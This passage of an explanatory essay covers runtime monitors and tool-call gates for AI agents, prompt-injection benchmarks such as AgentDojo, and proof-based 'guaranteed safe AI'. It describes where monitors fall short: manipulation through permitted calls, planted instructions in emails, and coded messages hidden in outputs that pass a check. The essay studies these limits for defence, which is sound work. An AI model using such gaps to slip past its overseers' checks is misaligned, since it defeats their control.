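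The certificate assumes that software samples from the model's raw probabilities, a setting called temperature 1. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely. If only two tokens are possible and the bad one has a probability of 10% at temperature 1, its probability rises to 25% at temperature 2. A certificate for one temperature therefore doesn't apply to another. The checker's mistakes also affect the certificate. For toxicity, the checker was a trained classifier, so the bound applies to what that classifier flags.

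To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled at random from a large collection of prompts, each pairing a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. On a privacy task, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection was risky for every model, meaning the model had more than a 10% chance of outputting a leaked email address. The 42% applies to that collection, with every prompt equally likely, and ordinary users' prompts would give a different figure.

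Wadhwa and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues that computes a lower bound on the probability of harmful output, again for individual prompts. The method can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. Statistical certificates use random samples to estimate how often a model fails, and they hold only for the distribution the samples came from.

All of this becomes much harder as responses get longer, because the number of probable beginnings grows. An agent's run can include thousands of tokens, interrupted by emails and web pages that nobody can predict.

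### What a monitor can enforce

An agent affects the world through tool calls, which are structured requests such as `send_email(to, body)` that ordinary software carries out. A runtime monitor can check each call before it takes effect. The monitor checks only the next step, so it avoids the undecidable problem of determining what a program will ever do.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only stop the program. The monitor observes a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It has no information about future steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule even if later steps might have repaired the damage. It must also act after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up in a finite record. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties.

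The rule "every request eventually gets an answer" fails the last condition, and rules about information flow fail the first. Suppose an agent reads a customer's credit history and then writes to a third party, "We can't offer instalments." Whether the message reveals anything about the history depends on what the agent would have written if the history had been different, which the record of a single run doesn't show.

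A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "Answer every customer within an hour" is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) studies monitors that can insert and suppress actions as well as halt a program. For example, a program may be required to release every file it has locked. A monitor that halts the program halfway leaves the file locked, but one that can insert actions can release the file first. This extra power depends on knowing something about how runs end, such as that every program signals before it exits. If the program could produce any sequence of actions and the monitor must pass on each acceptable action immediately,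 such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor that may delay actions can do more. In one of Bauer and colleagues' examples, a monitor for a market holds back "take the apples" until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. An agent's calls often can't be delayed this way, because the agent may need the result of one call before it can choose the next. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proved that gates can enforce only safety properties if they must allow or block each irreversible call immediately and leave every compliant run unchanged. Such gates can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because they can't recall a payment that has already gone out.

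### Rules on tool calls

Each rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount is above a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm. The system has been applied to agents that run code, to robots and to self-driving cars.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to allow or forbid each tool call depending on its arguments. The rules can compare numbers, look up values in a list or match text patterns. "Forbid" rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It applies these rules without using a language model.

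A language model does write the rules, because each task needs different ones. It starts from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a change to $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver compares the new policy $P'$ with the old policy $P$ by searching for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ blocks. If the old policy allows messages to anyone and the new one allows them only to Alice, no such call exists. If the policies are swapped, a message to Bob is such a call, so the change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow. Even if instructions planted in an email that the agent reads mislead the model that writes the rules, that model can't grant new permissions without approval.

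On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests in which planted instructions are meant to redirect an agent, Shi and colleagues cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. But in that experiment the system approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not apply. The 1.0% measures how well the language model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on correct and complete policies.

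Other systems from 2026 prove more about the gate itself. *Agenra* (2026) runs its gate in Lean and proves the gate's main properties. The gate checks each call against the state of the task and uses up any quota or approval the call needs before the tool runs. The proofs assume, among other things, that the Python code passes calls to Lean correctly and that the tools behave as expected. The gate can confirm that an approval exists but not that the reviewer was right to give it.

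*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written company policies into gates that return a decision within microseconds. These gates rely only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims. If the agent claims that a customer qualifies for a refund, the gate ignores the claim unless a tool result supports it. If a compiled rule is wrong, the gate still enforces it exactly.

A set of rules can also be vacuous, meaning that it would never block anything, like a property whose input set is empty. Ray showed that no algorithm can always tell whether a set of rules is vacuous if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up. An algorithm can always tell for spending caps, quotas and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws permission".

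### "Send no customer record outside the company"

Suppose a company wants to enforce this rule on an office agent. The simplest version looks only at the address. In Progent's notation it would be roughly:

```
allow send_email when { to match "^[a-z.]+@ourfirm\.example$" }
```

Since the gate blocks whatever no rule allows, the agent could never write to a supplier. A better version takes account of what the agent has already done. Schneider gives almost this rule as an example, a monitor with two states that forbids sending anything after the program has read a file. Here the monitor starts in the state "no record read" and allows email to anyone. When the agent opens a customer record, the monitor switches to "record read" and from then on allows email only to company addresses. A working day might look like this:

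| Call | State before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Email a supplier to ask for a price list | no record read | allow |
| Open a customer's order | no record read | allow, and switch state |
| Email the order to a colleague | record read | allow |
| Email a supplier to ask when part 4417 will be in stock | record read | block |
| Email the order to projects@ourfirm.example | record read | allow |

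The fourth call is harmless because the question contains nothing about the customer. The monitor tracks only whether the agent has opened a record, not what the message contains, so it blocks the call. The fifth call is harmful if the address is a mailing list that includes an outside contractor, because the order then leaves the company even though the address has the required ending. The monitor enforces the rule as written, but the rule restricts addresses, while the company wants to control who reads the message.

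How much the rule restricts an agent depends on the agent's job. It will hardly affect an agent that drafts internal reports. A customer-service agent repeatedly opens a record and then writes to someone outside the company, so the rule would stop nearly all of its work. It would also stop the agent from sending customers copies of their own records, which the company may be obliged to do.

One way to block fewer harmless calls is to track the data instead of the agent. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule that forbids uploading a file if the agent copied it from a sensitive one and has not rewritten it since. The rule is exact when the agent uses separate tools for writing and copying files, because the operation is then clear from each call. It is only approximate when the agent uses a general command line, where each call is a string of text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM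 Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that rules about an agent's history need reliable records of where data came from.

The company could also have a language model judge whether each message contains customer data. The judge would let the question about part 4417 through, but it can be wrong. The company could then aim for a statistical guarantee, like the one Ray describes, by using known violations to set how suspicious a message must look before the gate blocks it. If an agent makes 20 calls and the company accepts a 5% chance of a violation per run, the judge may miss at most 0.25% of violations. With $n$ known violations, this method can't certify a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$, so the company would need at least 399 of them. It must also assume that future violations resemble the known ones, as if both came from the same pool in random order, and an attacker has an incentive to make that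 assumption false.

In Ray's test, each half of the data contained only about 17 violations. When the permitted miss rate was 5%, the method made all 23 judges block every request. At 10%, one of the better judges missed about 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless requests.

### What gates cost in completed tasks

Ray also ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate, and again with each of two gates that use a language model as the judge:

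| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks, but the agent completed almost a third fewer tasks. The lenient gate reduced task completion only slightly, and its effect on attacks could be due to chance. Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. On 389 paired tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but five succeeded only with it. A company therefore can't work out a gate's effect from the logs of an agent that ran without one.

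Fixed rules on tool names and arguments seem to interfere less with an agent's tasks. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained task success on AgentDojo and on a second set of tests, where the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Such benchmarks suit this approach because most tasks have a clear goal and need few tools. An agent with a vaguer assignment would need broader permissions or more frequent approvals.

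Rules can even help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied a benchmark whose tools do not block forbidden changes and which scores only the final state of a database. An agent that wrongly changes a booking may be unable to undo it. Small checks on the tools' arguments and the database blocked some of these mistakes while the agent could still recover, and the share of completed tasks rose. Whether rules help or hurt therefore depends on whether they mostly block the agent's errors or steps its job requires.

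### Allowed actions and the agent's aims

A gate's guarantee concerns the interface between the agent and its tools. Under the guarantee stated in *ActGov* (2026), a tool runs if and only if the gate returns "allow" for a short record of the call and its context. Like a shield's guarantee, this one holds regardless of which model proposes the calls.

For the same reason, the guarantee gives no information about what the agent is trying to do. It holds whether the agent never attempts a forbidden call or attempts one at every step. The log of blocked calls provides some evidence of which is the case, but the log may be empty only because the agent had no occasion to try.

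The agent can also still make any choice that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope harmful text in the agent's answers and manipulation that works entirely through permitted calls, such as persuading a shopping agent to favour one seller among several valid ones. A purchasing agent that may buy from any approved supplier could pick the most expensive one every time without breaking a rule.

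An agent's written reasoning doesn't guarantee what it will do. Wadhwa and colleagues examined two models that reason in text before they answer. For cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed a security checker, they bounded the probability that the final answer would also pass. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing. When the reasoning decided to refuse a request for toxic text, the answer was risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases. How well a stated plan predicts the action evidently varies greatly with the task, but a gate that checks the action itself doesn't rely on the plan.

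## Proving safety against a model of the world

A gate on tool calls controls which calls an agent makes, but not what happens afterwards. To prove that an action won't cause harm, a verifier needs a description of how the world responds to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems around proofs of this kind. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex. They place several earlier plans in the same family, including Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal and Safeguarded AI, David Dalrymple's programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

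A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

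The shield that stopped a car short of a cliff had all three components on a small scale: a braking model, a rule against going over the edge, and a calculation of the safe states. The AI can remain a black box, as it can with a shield, because the verifier can check each output separately.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for powerful systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Even a simple statistical guarantee takes a lot of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, though a car that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. An engineer who wanted 95% confidence that the rate was lower would need about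 three million miles without a failure, and the result would hold only if other drivers kept behaving as they did during the test.

### From a proposed action to a proof

Suppose an AI system manages a reservoir that contains 92 million cubic metres of water and overflows at 100 million. Let $V_k$ be the volume after $k$ days, $i_k$ the water that flows in during the next day, and $r$ the daily release, all in millions of cubic metres. The world model is

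$$V_{k+1} = V_k + i_k - r,$$

together with a limit on the inflow: on any day, the chance that $i_k$ exceeds 4 is at most 1 in 10,000. The specification is that the chance of an overflow in the next three days must be at most 1 in 1,000.

To save water for generating electricity, the AI proposes releasing only 1 million a day. The verifier assumes an inflow of 4 million each day and gets $92 + 3 \times (4 - 1) = 101$. It can't prove that the plan is safe, so the system blocks it. The AI then proposes releasing 2 million a day, which gives at most $92 + 3 \times (4 - 2) = 98$. An overflow now requires an inflow above 4 million on at least one of the three days. The chance of that is at most 3 in 10,000, which is within the limit, so the system carries out the plan. Anyone can check this proof without knowing how the AI arrived at its proposal.

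The plan the system blocked may also have been safe. Three straight days of maximum inflow might almost never happen, but the model does not rule them out.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths, and entries in the same row of this table don't necessarily belong together.

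| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | human judges' impressions | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
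| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written formal rules for limited properties | randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | formal logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | formal parts written by AI and audited by people | the same search, also using internal states |
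| 6 | | hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | a method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They want at least level 8 for the verifier, but a system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it. The reservoir's model reaches level 3 if hydrologists have audited it. Its specification is also at level 3, and the proof is at level 10. The stop-sign property from the first section, in which a second network defines what a stop sign is, has a level 4 specification. ACAS Xu property 3 needs no world model, since it relates only a network's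 inputs to its outputs.

Level 4 for the world model is very ambitious. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to show that a molecule is safe to swallow, because its safety also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, such as "at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of overflow." "As little chance of overflow as possible" doesn't meet this requirement, and a powerful system that pursued it could take increasingly extreme measures for smaller and smaller gains.

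### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, names Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that the proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself", only about a simplified representation of it. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing. A short circuit could have stopped even correct software from working.

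The essay replies that a model has to be sound but not exact. The reservoir model can support a proof without forecasting tomorrow's inflow. This also answers much of Dickson's objection that a proof would need detailed data about the starting state. If the gauge may be wrong by 1 million cubic metres, the verifier can start from 93 instead of 92, and the second plan still passes with 99. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly. The model can list everything a driver might do at a junction instead of predicting whether the driver will stop, and the verifier has to prove the plan safe in every case.

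Conservative models, like conservative shields, can force a system to take unnecessary precautions. If the hydrologists are less certain and so raise the inflow limit from 4 to 6 million, the smallest release the verifier can approve rises from 1.33 to 3.33 million a day. In an ordinary week with an inflow of 2 million a day, the reservoir would then shrink steadily for no good reason.

Dickson also complains that supporters promise failure rates of zero. The essay calls this a false choice between certainty and rough estimates, since a verifier can prove that a probability is at most 1%. That is right, but the proof is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. A hundred years of daily records with no inflow above 4 million would be just enough to support 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, assuming that the days are independent and the climate doesn't change. Independence is doubtful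 because floods last for days. Supporting one in a million would take about 8,200 years of records. The essay also allows a weaker guarantee, in which an estimate would become correct with unlimited computation. With finite computation, the estimate may miss a whole type of failure, so it shouldn't carry much weight in a decision about a dangerous system.

Errors in the model also add up over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proof over $n$ steps deserves a confidence of at least

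$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 1 in 10,000 per day, this is 99.97% for three days but only about 69% for ten years. Dickson objects that guarantees may hold only for short periods. The essay's answer is a design in which the verifier proves that a simpler backup controller can always recover from wherever the AI's next few steps lead. For the reservoir, the backup could open the gates fully and release 6 million a day, which lowers the water whenever the inflow stays within 4 million. The system can then run on a series of short proofs, and if the AI fails to produce the next one, the backup takes over. This removes the need to prove long plans safe, but the chance that the model is wrong still grows with every day of operation.

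Both the paper and the essay also propose a runtime monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to the backup when they disagree. This works when the world departs from the model slowly. If a dam upstream broke and sent 15 million cubic metres into a reservoir that already held 98 million, the monitor would detect the flood too late, just as an adaptive shield can detect ice when the car no longer has room to stop. The essay's example of a good approximation is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beats most people, but its misses are harmless, and the essay acknowledges that the simulation has no certified error bound.

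Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general replies. First, they argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weak because the AI's knowledge could be spread over billions of weights that no expert can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. An AI with a poor model could also do great damage by accident. Second, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but the assumptions differ in kind. A proof covers only what the model contains, while a road test includes whatever is on the road, even things nobody thought to model.

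Conservative models suit machines whose surroundings have known limits and change slowly enough for a backup to work. They are much less useful for an agent that sends emails, because the reader of an email might do almost anything. A verifier that has to allow for every possible reaction can approve almost no email.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm is hard to define formally, and give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the person's circumstances and on later events, so a formal definition would need a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box network.

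An engineer can replace the real aim with something easier to define, but a system that searches hard for good plans will tend to find cases where the two differ. The reservoir's specification limits overflow but leaves out the town downstream. If the river floods the town at 5 million cubic metres a day, a plan to release 6 million still satisfies the specification, and the backup controller releases that much. Adding a limit for the town is easy once someone has thought of it, but rechecking the proof would never reveal the omission, because the proof is valid for the original specification.

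Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult because most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different sets of preferences equally well.

The most practical reply is to start with narrow tasks. The paper lists computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. An engineer can describe each forbidden event in terms of the device. The guarantee covers only that event, so a synthesiser that provably can't make any pathogen on a list might still make one that isn't on it. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend such proofs to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips.

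Another reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each component. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a reasonable rule about positions and speeds. In the paper's example, a self-driving car follows a set of rules ranked by priority in situations its designers have modelled, and a smaller core set in all others. This helps a great deal with vehicles, where most serious harm comes from collisions, but less with an assistant that gives medical or financial advice, because the harm can't be defined in similar physical terms.

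The essay also lists the objection that a very capable AI could hide something harmful in an output that passes the check, such as a coded message in a document. The reservoir plan leaves little room for this because it is a single number, but a long report leaves plenty.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree, so that people can decide which is right. Both points are reasonable, but the first shows only that other approaches share the problem, and the second still depends on people being able to recognise the right answer. The objection about harm has a good answer for narrow tasks, but not yet for a general assistant.

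### Proofs that cost years of work

Until recently, critics could also object that proofs took far too much work. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped in 2024 that AI would take over this work. They argued that even an untrusted AI could do it safely if it interacted only with a theorem prover, because a small program can check each proof.

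This has largely happened for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with generated inputs. Each test's entry point is a small program that passes the input to the library. The researchers turned these tests into properties stating that the library does not crash on any input, rather than just the inputs tried.

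EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 entry points and every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory that it shouldn't). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all. Claude wrote the proofs and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The project took a few weeks.

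Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenNET puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, which would take one person 18,000 years at seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, since machine-written proofs can be long-winded and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the full correctness proved for seL4. Even allowing for these differences, no team of people could have done the work in weeks.

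The proofs rely on a small world model of a RISC-V processor and the behaviour of Linux. The model assumes a single-threaded program with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory. Most computers use other processors, and a proof about RISC-V instructions doesn't apply to the instructions compiled for them. The guarantee also doesn't cover functions that the entry points never call, and a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies it. Claude couldn't prove every target. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those it failed on, along with some of the proofs and the components that the proofs assume are correct, so that others can check them.

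Other teams have since removed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on the far more common x86 processors. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's AI agents went well beyond crashes and proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.

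### Where the difficulty has gone

Another criticism of formal verification, which the recent projects largely support, is that it moves the difficulty instead of removing it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code, had a model describe some software in formal terms and got 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but finding them didn't show that the remaining code was correct. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs, which Claude could do with little help.

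Moving the difficulty can still help a lot if what remains is short enough to review. Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines and the Lean proof checker. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same division of labour for the cryptographic library used in Windows, with agents writing the proofs and people reviewing the main properties and the formal versions of the published standards.

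Faults can still get in through code that the proof doesn't cover. *who watches the watchers* reports that testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the program needed to run. The remedy is to extend the proof to that software, which is a familiar kind of work that machines are now good at.

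The objection about cost is therefore much weaker for software, and some of the narrow tasks on Dalrymple and colleagues' list, such as the computer that can't be logged in to without credentials, look much more achievable than they did in 2024. The other two objections remain, because these projects started with most of what the critics say is missing. A processor's manual describes how it responds to each instruction, and a cryptographic standard defines the right output. Even "this program never crashes" concerns only the program. Proving that its messages never crash any other computer on the internet would take a model of all those computers, including their undiscovered bugs. No manual describes how customers or patients will respond to an agent, and a faster prover wouldn't provide that description.
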